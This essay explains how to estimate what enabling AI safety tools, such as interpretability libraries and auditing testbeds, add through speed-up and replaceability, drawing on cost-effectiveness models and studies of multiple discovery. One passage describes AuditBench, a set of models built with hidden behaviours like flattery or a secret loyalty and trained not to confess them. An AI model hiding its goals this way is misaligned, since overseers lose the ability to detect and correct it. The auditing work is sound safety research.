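# Counterfactual speed-up and replaceability: estimating what research tools and frameworks contribute to AI safety

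## What the estimate asks

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems pursue aims their makers never intended. Some of it addresses the problem directly, for instance by training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Much of the rest is enabling research, which matters mainly because it helps other researchers. It may produce a tool, a testbed (a ready-made setting for experiments) or a conceptual framework. A downstream result is a later finding or method that used the enabling work.

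To judge what a piece of enabling research contributed, people estimate how much sooner downstream results arrived because of it and whether someone else would soon have produced a substitute. Both estimates depend on what would have happened if nobody had done the work, a counterfactual that no one can observe. Funders and researchers still have to choose between projects, and choosing to fund one tool over another implies some view of that counterfactual.

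TransformerLens is a tool, an open-source software library for interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models. Researchers can use it to load a GPT-2-style language model, record the intermediate numbers the model computes, and edit, remove or replace them while the model runs. Neel Nanda wrote it after leaving the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic. Working independently, Nanda found plenty of open software for training and running models but very little for examining their internals, and wanted to make the time between having an idea for an experiment and seeing its result as short as possible.

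Alignment auditing is the search for hidden or unintended behaviours in an AI system. Comparing auditing methods requires models that are known to hide something, and earlier work offered only a handful. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released a testbed of 56 language models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. It also released the training data and an automated investigator, so other teams don't have to start by building their own test models.

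The same project shows how a conceptual framework can influence an experiment. After the implanting, many of the models readily confessed when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to, because they wanted results that would carry over to more capable models that might competently hide their misalignment (aims at odds with what the developers intended). They cite a 2023 analysis by Joe Carlsmith for that possibility. The analysis gave them a reason to train the models this way, though it supplied no code or data.

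### One comparison

Estimating what TransformerLens contributed means asking how much sooner interpretability results came because of it, and whether someone else would have written something as good. Both questions can be answered by comparing the actual world with one that differs only in that Nanda never wrote the library. In that other world, some researchers use clumsier software, others write their own scripts, and at some point someone may publish a library that does the job. The date of that publication largely determines when the results that depend on it appear. A careful estimate of the speed-up therefore already accounts for a replacement, and someone who estimates six months and then halves it because "somebody would have built it anyway" has probably counted the replacement twice.

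Replaceability is how likely someone else would have been to produce an adequate substitute, and how soon. It can be expressed as a replacement rate, the chance per year that a substitute appears given that none has yet. Economists call this a hazard rate.

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as "adequate". *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes a system that Anthropic built for its own interpretability work, and the TransformerLens documentation credits Garçon as the inspiration for the library's core features. So a comparable tool existed first, but it was of little use to researchers outside Anthropic, which was Nanda's complaint. Its existence still suggests that several people already knew what such a library should look like.

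The result of the comparison can also be negative. *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, an article by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a bystander who pushes paramedics aside and revives an accident victim but damages the victim's spine, when the paramedics would have brought about a full recovery. The article also raises the equivalent danger in research, that a new project stops somebody else from starting a better one.

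### Lead and speed-up

Suppose a programmer publishes a tool in January 2022. If the programmer had done something else, another team would have published a substitute in January 2024. A research group uses the tool to reach an important result in January 2025. Without the tool, the group would have reached it in July 2025.

| | Actual world | World without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| A usable tool exists | January 2022 | January 2024 (the substitute) |
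| The downstream result arrives | January 2025 | July 2025 |

The lead is the time between the arrival of a tool or idea and the date a substitute would have arrived without it, here 24 months. The speed-up is how much sooner, in calendar time, a downstream result came because the tool or idea existed, here six months.

The group spent the other eighteen months waiting. Suppose the result also required a more capable open model, which no company published until the spring of 2024. By then the group had spent two years becoming skilled with the tool, but it could not get the result until the model came out. If the tool had never existed, the group would have started using the substitute in January 2024, needed an extra half-year to learn what it would otherwise have known already, and finished in July 2025. A shortage of computing power or trained people would have had a similar effect. Because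 research usually depends on several things at once, the speed-up is usually much shorter than the lead, and for most purposes the lead can be treated as an upper limit on it.

A tool has a single lead, but it can speed up each downstream result by a different amount. Another group, with no need for the new model, might have gained nearly the full two years. A third might have gained nothing, because the tool did not help it. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this unusually directly by giving their automated investigator one auditing tool at a time and measuring how often it found the implanted behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and no added tool, 58.0% with the best tool, and 30.9% with transcript summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program that Anthropic had released a few months earlier. This doesn't settle how useful Petri is, since the test used only its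 default scenarios, which cover a fairly narrow range of misbehaviour, and the summaries did help with one behaviour that the unaided investigator tended to miss. But it does show how little one can infer about a tool's speed-up from its existence and use.

In the example, taking away either the tool or the new model would have delayed the result. Splitting the credit between them is a further problem, which people sometimes address with Shapley values (each party's average added value over all the orders in which the parties could have joined).

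### Where the reasoning comes from

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, did much to spread the habit in AI safety of comparing a choice with what would have happened otherwise. 80,000 Hours, which grew out of the movement, applied this comparison to careers. If a surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations had chosen another career, someone else would probably have taken the post and performed most of the same operations, so the surgeon's choice of career probably saved far fewer than a hundred people. 80,000 Hours' *Just what is making a difference*, an early post that the organisation has since marked as out of date, concluded that for most people the difference made by taking a conventionally ethical job is almost zero.

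The philosopher William MacAskill (2014) put the argument in academic form in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. Sophie, a graduate, could take a charity job in which she would save ten lives a week. Such jobs are competitive, so if she declines, the charity hires someone slightly less efficient who saves nine. By accepting, Sophie therefore saves one additional life a week. MacAskill conceded in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complicated. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, had already worked on this complication, in which the replacement leaves another post, someone else fills it, and so on down a chain.

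Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, later thought that the organisation had oversold replaceability. Its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) apologises to readers whom the argument may have put off valuable jobs. Todd still held that true impact is smaller than it looks, but pointed out that nobody knows how much smaller, and that half of a large impact is still large. The employer might have found nobody else suitable. The person hired is often much better than the runner-up, who does something useful elsewhere. The same points apply to tools. Perhaps nobody else would have built the tool, or the substitute would have been worse. The person who would have built it is also free to work on another project, which should count towards the impact of building the tool.

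A hospital advertises a vacancy and fills it, so the career version of the argument depends mostly on how good the replacement is. In research, it may take years for someone else to make the same discovery. Carl Shulman accounted for this delay on the 80,000 Hours blog, using the example of Norman Borlaug, the agronomist whose high-yielding wheat helped to end famine in South Asia. Shulman argued that without Borlaug, others would eventually have made the same discoveries. Scarcity would have drawn money into the research, and fertilisers would have delivered some of the gain even with the old crops. Borlaug therefore brought the technology forward by years rather than making it possible. Some people credit him with saving a billion lives. Counting only the years gained, Shulman estimated that he very likely saved millions or more.

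Historians and sociologists of science had reached a related idea much earlier by studying multiple discovery, in which two or more people or teams independently make the same finding or invention. A finding made only once is called a singleton. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of some 150 multiples, and in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) the sociologist Robert Merton wrote that the record contains thousands. He noted that the idea of multiple discovery had itself been rediscovered for centuries. Merton took these cases to suggest that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators attend to the problem. If he was right, a new tool changes when a discovery becomes inevitable, and a speed-up is a measure of that change.

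Oxygen is a standard example. Carl Wilhelm Scheele discovered it in 1772, and Joseph Priestley discovered it independently in 1774. *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* uses the case to separate the impact of a discovery from the value that one discoverer added. The impact of discovering oxygen was huge, but the value Scheele added was rather low because Priestley was two years behind.

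### Who has to decide, and when

Researchers face the question when they pick a project. John Wentworth's 2024 post *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries* advises those who want a large counterfactual impact to model their work on discoveries that nobody else was close to making. Replies to the post suggested logical induction as a candidate. This is a theoretical framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements, developed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. The reader who assessed it reviewed the earlier work and judged that nobody else had been close. Other replies were more cautious. It is hard to confirm that a discovery had no close rivals, because a rival who was months away stops when the winner publishes. Being only slightly ahead may also be worth a great deal if important discoveries have to come in sequence, since making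 one a year earlier then brings forward all those after it.

Another choice is between doing research and helping others do it. In its article on counterfactuals, 80,000 Hours estimates that an assistant who saves a researcher 10% of their time has about 10% as much impact as the researcher. This assumes that a speed gain (how much faster tasks get done) produces an equal value gain (how much more valuable the whole output becomes), which may not hold if the researcher spends the saved time on their least promising experiments.

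A grant-maker has to answer the question within a budget. In 2025, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) issued a *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research in 21 areas, planning roughly $40 million in grants over five months. Applicants offering a testbed competed with applicants who wanted to use one. The grant-maker also has to ask who else would have paid. Funging happens when one funder's grant causes another funder to spend its money elsewhere, and crowding out is the fall in other people's spending on a purpose when someone new pays for it.

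AI companies decide whether to build a tool, then whether to release it, and later whether to keep maintaining it. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the release of software for tracing some of the steps a model takes towards an output, so that anyone could build on the method. The case for Anthropic's *Petri* was that it automates much of the substantial engineering needed to build an alignment evaluation by hand, from setting up environments to scoring the results. Three months after Petri's release, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reported that others, including the UK AI Security Institute, had adopted it. In May 2026 Anthropic handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Adoption is encouraging, but a count of users doesn't show what they would have used instead.

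All these decisions need a forecast, an estimate made before the work, while praise, prizes and histories of the field rely on a verdict, an estimate made afterwards. Owen Cotton-Barratt explains why the two differ by imagining a problem that is solved completely once spending reaches a fixed amount, and not at all before then. A graph of success against spending, drawn afterwards, is a single step. Beforehand, nobody knows where the step lies, and that uncertainty smooths the graph into a gradual slope. Speed-ups behave the same way. If a grant-maker gives a proposed testbed a one in four chance of bringing a result six months sooner, and otherwise expects it to change nothing, the forecast is a speed-up of a month and a half. The verdict will be either six months or zero, and a zero would not show that the forecast was wrong.

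Shulman reports a forecast of this sort for HIV vaccines. A panel found that raising annual research spending from $900 million to $1 billion would bring very large benefits for its cost if the extra money brought a vaccine about five months sooner, against a baseline of 20 to 30 years. 80,000 Hours' *Can one person make a difference?* estimates the effect of David Nalin, who showed that cholera patients could drink the glucose and salt solution that doctors had been giving by tube or drip. The treatment has saved some 50 million lives in about 40 years, or 1.25 million a year, so if Nalin brought it forward by five months, he saved about 500,000 lives. According to a footnote, the five months is "just a guess" and the answer could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

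Hindsight therefore supplies only one of the two dates. In the example of the tool from 2022, we know that the result came in January 2025, but no record shows that it would have come in July 2025 without the tool. The substitute that would have appeared in January 2024 may also be missing from the record, if its would-be author saw that a good tool already existed and worked on something else.

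## From a lead in time to a value

The missing date has to come from a model. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, proposed a simple one for research in general. In his model, as in Shulman's treatment of Borlaug, extra work brings a solution forward rather than making it possible. The solution usually brings benefits every year, so the extra work is worth the benefits people gain during the additional time they have it.

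### What one dollar buys

Suppose a problem needs a fixed but unknown amount of work, and the world spends R(n) dollars on it in year n. If someone adds one dollar today and everyone else spends as planned, the world needs one dollar less of later spending to solve the problem. If the solution comes in year n, it arrives 1/R(n) years sooner, because that is how long the world takes to spend one dollar at that year's rate. In a field that spends $5 billion a year, an extra million dollars brings the solution forward by about an hour and three quarters.

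If having the solution a year sooner is worth B(n), the dollar has gained B(n)/R(n). Nobody knows n in advance, so Cotton-Barratt weights each year by p(n), the probability that the solution arrives in that year:

expected value of one dollar = sum over all years n of p(n) × B(n) / R(n)

To make this usable, Cotton-Barratt holds B constant and assumes spending grows by a fixed percentage each year. The remaining unknown is the difficulty of the problem, which people often can't estimate to within a factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt suggests treating each doubling of total spending, from the amount spent so far up to some upper amount, as equally likely to bring the solution. When spending grows at a steady rate, each doubling takes the same number of years, so the chance of success is the same every year until spending reaches the upper amount.

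The growth rate then affects the sum in two ways. Faster growth packs the chance of success into fewer years, which raises the value of a dollar. But it also makes later budgets bigger, so that a dollar moves a later solution by less. For small growth rates the two effects cancel almost exactly, and what remains is

expected value of one dollar ≈ B·p / (R(0)·log(y/z))

where

- B is the annual benefit of having the solution;
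- R(0) is current annual spending on the problem, counting labour and other inputs as well as money;
- z is total spending to date, and y is some larger total;
- p is the probability that the solution arrives by the time total spending reaches y;
- log is the natural logarithm.

Cotton-Barratt's example is nuclear fusion. Suppose annual spending is $5 billion, a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and there is a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has so far. If success were certain this year, each extra dollar would be worth 1,000/5, or $200. Multiplying this by 0.5/log(100), or 0.5/4.6, to account for the uncertainty gives about $22 per extra dollar.

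In the formula, B is the scale of the problem, 1/R(0) is how neglected it is, and p/log(y/z) is how tractable it is. These match an informal checklist that 80,000 Hours and the charity evaluator GiveWell already used for choosing causes. Cotton-Barratt hadn't set out to reproduce the checklist and took the match as some evidence for it. The match also shows that errors in tractability, the factor people find hardest to guess, change the estimate least. If fusion needs 10,000 times past spending for an even chance, the estimate falls only from $22 to about $11.

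Errors in R(0) matter more, because halving it doubles the answer, and it is harder to estimate than it looks. Giving What We Can's *How valuable is medical research?* (2014) applies a related model by Cotton-Barratt. It puts world spending on medical research at around $270 billion a year, but its calculation uses $600 billion, a median guess at the value of all inputs, including talent and progress in other fields.

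The fusion figure depends on these assumptions:

1. Other funders don't react to the extra money.
2. Nobody benefits until the problem is completely solved.
3. In any one year, a brand-new solution is worth as much as one that people have been using for a decade.
4. Spending on the problem grows at a constant rate.
5. Each doubling of total spending up to y is equally likely to bring the solution.
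6. The benefit, in today's money, is the same whenever the solution arrives. This is plausible if the benefit grows with the economy.

Cotton-Barratt thought that in most cases these would cause an error of at most a factor of two or three. The third assumption probably fits enabling research least well, because researchers get better at using a tool or framework the longer they have it. The fifth fails when people already know a slow way to reach the goal. Much of the probability is then concentrated at the amount of work the slow way takes, which the smooth formula doesn't capture. Interpretability researchers without a good library were in roughly this position, because they could always write their own scripts.

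A second, smaller benefit is that when the solution arrives a dollar early, some funder has a dollar left over for other work. In the fusion case, if spending grows at the rate of interest and the original donor values that dollar at 80 cents, this adds about nine cents to the $22.

### From the lead to the speed-up

Cotton-Barratt considers a dollar that buys more of the same work, whereas a tool speeds up the work until a substitute appears and its advantage ends. To value a tool, we therefore need to estimate its expected lead over a substitute and the fraction of that lead that turns into earlier results.

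Let h be the replacement rate. If h stays constant, the probability that no substitute has appeared after u years is e^(−hu). With h at 0.5 a year, that is 61% after one year, 37% after two and 8% after five. (A rate of 0.5 thus means a 39% chance of a substitute within the first year. It would be 50% only if the rate didn't act continuously.) Now suppose there is a deadline T years away, after which an earlier result makes no difference. Any lead beyond T is worthless, so we count it as T. Adding up the probability that the tool is still the only one, over every moment from now until T, gives

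expected lead = (1 − e^(−hT)) / h

Medical statisticians use the same quantity to compare treatments. *Restricted mean survival time* defines it as the average survival time counted only up to a fixed horizon, and describes it as a life expectancy over that many years. Here, survival time corresponds to the length of the lead, which ends when the substitute arrives.

With h = 0.5 and T = 5, the expected lead is about 1.8 years. Without the deadline, it would be 1/h, or 2 years.

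Suppose the tool triples the speed of 30% of the work in a project. That part now takes 10% of the original project time, so the tool saves 20%. The expected speed-up is the 22-month lead multiplied by 0.2, or about 4.4 months.

An example shows why multiplying is right. If the substitute arrives after exactly 22 months, a group with the tool will by then have done work that would have taken 27.5 months without it, while the same group without the tool will have done 22 months' worth. The gap is 5.5 months of work at the old pace. Both versions of the group then have a tool, so the one that is behind works through the gap at the new pace, which takes 5.5 × 0.8 = 4.4 months.

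The argument holds only if the project is under way for the whole lead and uses the tool throughout. If it uses the tool only at the end, after the substitute has arrived, the speed-up is zero. The argument also requires that the substitute is just as good and that the group switches to it at once. An inferior substitute or a slow switch increases the speed-up.

The 4.4 months is also an average over very different outcomes. There is an 8% chance that no substitute appears within five years, in which case the speed-up is 12 months. In half the cases, the substitute arrives within 17 months and the speed-up is less than 3.5 months.

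If the tool is harder to replace, with h = 0.1, the expected lead is 3.9 years and the speed-up is about 9.4 months. The replacement rate is five times lower, but the speed-up only about doubles because the deadline now cuts off much of the lead.

### Steps that hold the project up

The 20% saving estimated so far assumes that researchers do one task after another. When tasks overlap, a tool can save a lot of work without saving any calendar time.

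Suppose a team wants to compare auditing methods. It has to train test models, which takes six months, and recruit human auditors, which takes four. The team can do both at once, and the comparison afterwards takes three months, so the project lasts nine. Then somebody releases a testbed that cuts the training time to one month. The project now lasts seven months, because recruiting still takes four. The testbed has saved five months of work but only two months of calendar time. If recruiting had taken six months, it would have saved no calendar time.

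Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, worked out the general method for engineering projects at the chemical company du Pont. They drew each job as an arrow, connected the arrows in the order of the work, and calculated the earliest and latest times each job could start and finish. If the time available for a job equals its duration, the job is critical, and delaying it delays the whole project by a comparable amount. The other jobs, called "floaters", have some slack. A chain of critical jobs from start to finish is a critical path, and a tool brings the result forward only if it shortens that path. Once it has shortened the path enough, another path becomes critical and the gains stop, as happened with the auditors.

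Kelley and Walker had estimates of how long it takes to pour concrete, and they thought applied research would benefit from similar scheduling. But they could not settle on a satisfactory measure of how critical a job is when durations are uncertain, and they called the difficulties partly philosophical. Estimates for research tools have the same problem. Someone building a testbed often can't know whether the shortage of test models or something else will be slowing researchers down two years later.

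Even when every step is on the critical path, the steps a tool doesn't speed up limit how much it can speed up the work as a whole. Amdahl (1967), an IBM computer designer, made this argument against relying on many processors working at once. Housekeeping (moving and managing data) made up about 40% of the instructions that computers ran in practice, and it apparently had to be done in sequence. Engineers might halve it, though Amdahl thought it very unlikely that they could cut it to a third of its size. The remaining housekeeping would limit the machine to between five and seven times its sequential speed, however many processors they added.

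The paper has no equations, but people now write its argument, Amdahl's law, as a formula. If a tool makes a share a of the work s times as fast, the whole project runs 1/((1 − a) + a/s) times as fast. For our tool that is 1/(0.7 + 0.1), or 1.25. A tool that did the same 30% of the work instantly would raise that figure only to 1.43, and the speed-up from 4.4 months to 6.6 months.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of a speed-up in coding is lost before software is released. They studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, using records of when and how they used AI tools. The most advanced tools, agents that write code autonomously, brought the cumulative rise in coding activity to 180%. According to MIT Sloan, the same developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. Judging the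 tools by lines of code or saved changes would therefore overstate their effect on releases about sixfold.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human steps in between. They estimate that AI and human effort have an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. A value this far below 1 means that adding more of one helps little without more of the other. The proportions may be different for research than for releasing an app, but research also has slow human steps, such as deciding what to test and judging whether a result is real.

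A reasonable objection to Amdahl's law is that people with faster tools attempt bigger things. Justin Rattner of Intel points out, in a note printed with a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, that the sequential part can become negligible on larger problems. Similarly, researchers with a fast tool may run experiments they would never have started without it. The result may then be better but no earlier, and a speed-up measured in months won't capture the gain.

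### Which input matters most

The table shows what happens to the 4.4 months when one input at a time is halved or doubled.

| Input | Value in the example | Speed-up if halved | Speed-up if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement rate h | 0.5 a year | 6.8 months | 2.4 months |
| Time to the deadline T | 5 years | 3.4 months | 4.8 months |
| Share of the work that the tool affects | 30% | 2.2 months | 8.8 months |
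| How many times faster that work goes | 3 | 2.2 months | 5.5 months |

The time a tool saves is directly proportional to the share of the work it speeds up, so for an equal proportional change, that share matters most. Tool-builders tend to advertise how many times faster a task goes, but increases beyond a factor of about three matter much less. Making 60% of the work 1.5 times as fast saves as much time as tripling the speed of 30%.

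The replacement rate h usually contributes most of the uncertainty. A research group can measure the share fairly well by timing its own work, but it can't measure h this way, and the main evidence for h is the historical record of multiple discovery. Reasonable people might put h anywhere between 0.1 and 2, and the speed-up falls from 9.4 months to 1.2 over that range. The deadline T matters mainly for tools that are hard to replace. Doubling T from five years to ten raises the speed-up from 9.4 months to about 15 if h is 0.1, but adds less than half a month if h is 0.5.

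When you're unsure of h, it's better to calculate the lead for each possible rate and then average the leads. Suppose you think the rate is equally likely to be 0.05, because nobody else cares about the problem, or 2, because another team is nearly finished. Over a five-year horizon, these rates give leads of 4.4 years and six months, which average about two and a half years. Averaging the rates first gives a rate of about 1, and wrongly puts the lead at about a year.

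The same mistake is possible with difficulty. In *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, finm (2024) warns that people who settle on one figure for how hard a problem is may wrongly conclude that their own effort will solve it. When the difficulty could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, extra effort adds only a little to the probability of a solution. Cotton-Barratt, replying to the post, agreed but noted that a single figure can also mislead in the other direction, because someone whose best guess is that no one will solve the problem ignores the chance that it is easier than it looks.

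### When a few months matter

If a result brings a steady benefit, the value of a speed-up is the number of months saved times the benefit per month times the chance that the result arrives at all. Comparing a tool with direct work on the same problem doesn't require estimating the benefit, because it is the same for both. One dollar of direct work brings the result forward by 1/R years, where R is the field's annual spending on the problem when the solution arrives, so a speed-up of 4.4 months, or 0.37 years, is worth 0.37 × R dollars of direct work. If R is $10 million, the tool did about as much as an extra $3.7 million in grants. This assumes that everyone working on the problem uses the tool. If groups with a quarter of the spending use it, the figure is closer to $900,000. A tool that helps with several problems has a value like this for each.

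How long the gain lasts can matter more than its size. The reply to *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries* about discoveries that come in sequence supposes that each is worth $1 billion a year. Making one of them a year early then yields an extra $1 billion every year for as long as the sequence continues. Giving What We Can instead assumes that later researchers gradually make up the difference, so the gain shrinks each year at the rate at which funding grows. With medical funding growing by 3% a year, the total comes to 33 times the first year's benefit, and the estimate for medical research as a whole is about $8,500 per extra year of healthy life. In a field whose funding grew by 30% a year, others would catch up sooner, and the total would be only a little over three times the first year's benefit.

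Neither calculation works when a result is needed by a certain date. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of breaking a cipher to read a single message, where there is no stream of later benefits to bring forward. Some people expect AI safety to be like this, because a method for controlling a dangerous system has to exist before the system does. If the date were known, a speed-up of 4.4 months would secure the full value of a project on course to finish three months late, but would add no value to one that was going to be two years late.

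The date is not known, though. In the reply to finm's post, Cotton-Barratt observed that uncertainty about when other technologies will arrive may mean that solving a problem earlier again brings a steady expected benefit. For example, if the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten years, and the project will finish within that period, there is a 4.4 in 120 chance, or just under 4%, that the deadline falls in the 4.4 months the tool saved. The tool is then worth nearly 4% of the value of having the result in time. The chance of making the difference is small, but finm thinks a small chance can fully justify the effort when the stakes are high enough, an attitude finm calls "moderate fatalism".

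## How often someone else makes the same discovery

Calculating a lead requires a replacement rate, and people who try to estimate one usually start with famous cases of multiple discovery.

### What a list can show

Cases of independent discovery are easy to find. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented incandescent light bulbs in 1880, Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959, and Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle invented the jet engine separately in the 1930s. Merton had collected 261 cases by 1961, according to (Roughly) Daily (2025), many more than were on Ogburn and Thomas's list.

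According to an article in the London Review of Books, Merton treated multiples, where two or more scientists make the same discovery independently, as the rule and singletons as the thing to explain, though most people find multiples surprising. Merton thought a singleton was a multiple that the winner had forestalled, because the others stopped once somebody published. Part of his evidence was that scientists guard their priority anxiously, which would make little sense if nobody else were close. On this view, the replacement rate is high for nearly every discovery.

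A discovery with only one known discoverer can't count against the theory, because others may have been working on it and stopped, and abandoned work rarely leaves a record. Scientists' worry about being beaten to a discovery is evidence that they believe they have rivals, but those rivals may not exist.

In the late 1970s, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed a different account, which explains simultaneous discoveries by chance without assuming that discoveries are inevitable. If many researchers independently attempt many ideas, and each attempt has a small chance of success, the number of successes per idea follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. If ideas average m successes each, a fraction e^(−m) of them get none, m·e^(−m) get exactly one, and the rest are multiples. Simonton found that this distribution fitted the mix of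 pairs, triplets and larger groups in the historical lists quite well, with m somewhat below one.

With m at 0.8, chance alone makes 35% of all discoveries multiples. It also leaves 45% of the ideas within reach undiscovered, which is hard to reconcile with Merton's "virtually inevitable". But the 35% depends on an extrapolation, because the lists contain no singletons and their number is inferred from the ratio of triplets to pairs. The collectors also picked famous cases, and if famous ideas attract more attempts than ordinary ones, the fitted average describes only the famous ones.

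Lists of simultaneous discoveries don't show how common they are, because no list gives the total number of discoveries. A list of 150 would be 10% of 1,500 discoveries but only 0.1% of 150,000. *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy's review of the research, concludes that the lists prove only that two people can have the same idea, then covers the studies that tried to measure how often this happens.

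### Counts with a denominator

In spring 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, asking whether anyone had ever published their result before they could. It had happened at least once to 63% of them, and more than once to 16%. These figures cover whole careers, so they are weaker support for Merton than they may seem. Only 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them to the result of their current project. Assuming that people were on average halfway through their projects and that the risk stays constant during a project, Clancy puts the risk per project at about 2.5%.

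The career figure and the project figure can both be right. If each project has a 2.5% chance of being scooped, a researcher has a 63% chance of being scooped at least once in about 39 projects, a high but plausible number for a long career. The 1.2% may be too low, because people who abandoned a project after a rival published could no longer report on it.

The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied structural biology, where teams that are beaten to publication still leave a record. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit models that fit their data in the Protein Data Bank, which normally keeps them confidential until publication. The deposits therefore show when two teams had finished work on closely related proteins before either had published. This happened for 2.9% of proteins from 1999 to 2017. Of all the study designs, this one comes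 closest to a census, although it misses teams that gave up before depositing anything.

Painter and colleagues instead built a dictionary of the technical words in papers on evolutionary medicine from 1991 to 2006, then looked for new words in papers from 2007 to 2011. A new word usually meant that someone had borrowed a concept from another field. Of the 3,488 new words that appeared again in a later year, 197 (5.6%) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. That is probably an overestimate, since one author can publish two papers with the same new word in a year. Clancy thinks 2% to 3% is more plausible.

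Michaël Bikard looked for pairs of papers that other scientists regularly cite together in the same brackets, on the theory that such pairs report the same finding. An algorithm found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, the database of biomedical papers, and many of them had appeared back to back in the same issue of a journal. PubMed holds 29.3 million papers, so simply dividing the number of pairs by the number of papers gives a rate of less than 0.04%. But the algorithm could only detect a pair if each paper had at least five citations and at least three papers citing both were available in full text. If one paper in ten met those conditions, the rate is a little under 0.4%. If one in a hundred did, it is 3.7%. Bikard's pairs are useful for studying what happens to co-discoverers, but they hardly narrow the estimate of how often scientists make the same discovery.

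Patents give the lowest figure. Until 2013, American law awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else filed first, so two applications for the same invention led to a formal dispute called an interference. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy counts each one as a real double invention and divides the total by the 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period, which gives 0.02%.

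A broader measure of reinvention gives a higher rate. Over about ten years, examiners cited about 14% of a large sample of patents as grounds for rejecting a later application. Many of those rejections were partial, and Clancy's upper estimate of real reinvention is 8% a decade, or about 0.8% a year. Even that could be too low, because most inventors search existing patents before they start and drop ideas that someone already owns.

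The studies' estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred, partly because the studies define "the same" differently. Painter and colleagues required the same word, and a patent interference required the same legal claim. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, social scientists have argued for decades, sometimes fiercely, over what makes two ideas "twins", because two people can reach the same idea by different routes and describe it in different words.

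All of these definitions are too strict for judging a research tool, because a substitute can be adequate without being identical. A testbed with different implanted behaviours may work just as well as the one that nobody built. Counts of identical discoveries therefore probably underestimate how fast adequate substitutes appear, though nobody has measured by how much.

### From losing a race to finding a replacement

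These studies measure how often two teams finish at about the same time, which is different from the replacement rate. Clancy connects the two with a thought experiment in which an idea takes a year to develop and there is a 2% to 3% chance that somebody else publishes it during that year. The thought experiment assumes that if the researcher drops the idea, that chance stays at 2% to 3% in every later year.

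The chance that nobody publishes in a given year is then 97% to 98%, so the chance that nobody repeats the work within 20 years is 54% to 67% (0.97 or 0.98 to the 20th power). If the project takes two years rather than one, the same 2% to 3% is spread over both years, and the chance that nobody repeats the work within 20 years rises to between 74% and 82%.

Applied to the example tool, with its five-year deadline and its saving of 20% of the work, different yearly chances give these results:

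| Yearly chance that someone else does the work | Chance that nobody has after 20 years | Expected lead | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 5.0 years | 12.0 months |
| 2.5% | 60% | 4.7 years | 11.3 months |
| 10% | 12% | 3.9 years | 9.3 months |
| 39% (h = 0.5) | under 0.01% | 1.8 years | 4.4 months |
| 86% (h = 2) | effectively zero | 0.5 years | 1.2 months |

With a deadline this close, it makes little difference whether the yearly chance of someone else making the same discovery is 0.1% or 10%, even though the long-run chances are very different. Most of the disagreement that matters is about yearly chances above 10%. The studies are least informative about that range because they average over thousands of ordinary papers and patents.

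### Ideas that look important beforehand

An average of 2% to 3% can hide large differences between proteins. To test this, Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein's structure would earn, using only what a scientist could have known before starting, such as how many papers already discussed the protein and whether it occurs in humans. The proteins with the highest predicted citations attracted many more teams. The most popular cluster of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster. Proteins that two teams solved independently also earned more citations afterwards, 26 over five years compared with 17 for the rest.

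Other, weaker evidence is consistent with this. Hagstrom found that scientists with more citations were more likely to have been beaten to a discovery, even after allowing for how many papers they had written. Patent examiners are also more likely to cite a patent against a later applicant if the patent is valuable, for example if its owner keeps paying the renewal fees.

Clancy supposes that an important idea has a 10% chance each year of being discovered independently, which leaves only a 12% chance that nobody else discovers it within 20 years. The 10% is an assumption meant to show how much the conclusion depends on the rate. Clancy believes that science has plenty of redundancy in its main findings but very little in the details.

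The ideas most at risk of long delay are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Few people work on them, so if the one interested researcher gives up, decades may pass before anyone else tries. Estimating a replacement rate from how much a tool or idea matters today is therefore risky, because someone who knows that a library became standard tends to assume that rivals were racing to write one. A better basis is the number of people who wanted it and had the skills to build it in the year before it appeared.

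These findings push an estimate in opposite directions. A project that everybody recognises as valuable brings a large benefit but has only a short lead over others. An obscure project that turns out to be important has a long lead, but few people would have expected it to matter.

### When the rate changes over time

Clancy's conversion assumes that the yearly chance of someone else making the discovery never changes, but Clancy doubts this. A missing discovery may become easier to make as people fill in the knowledge around it, or the field may move on before anyone makes it.

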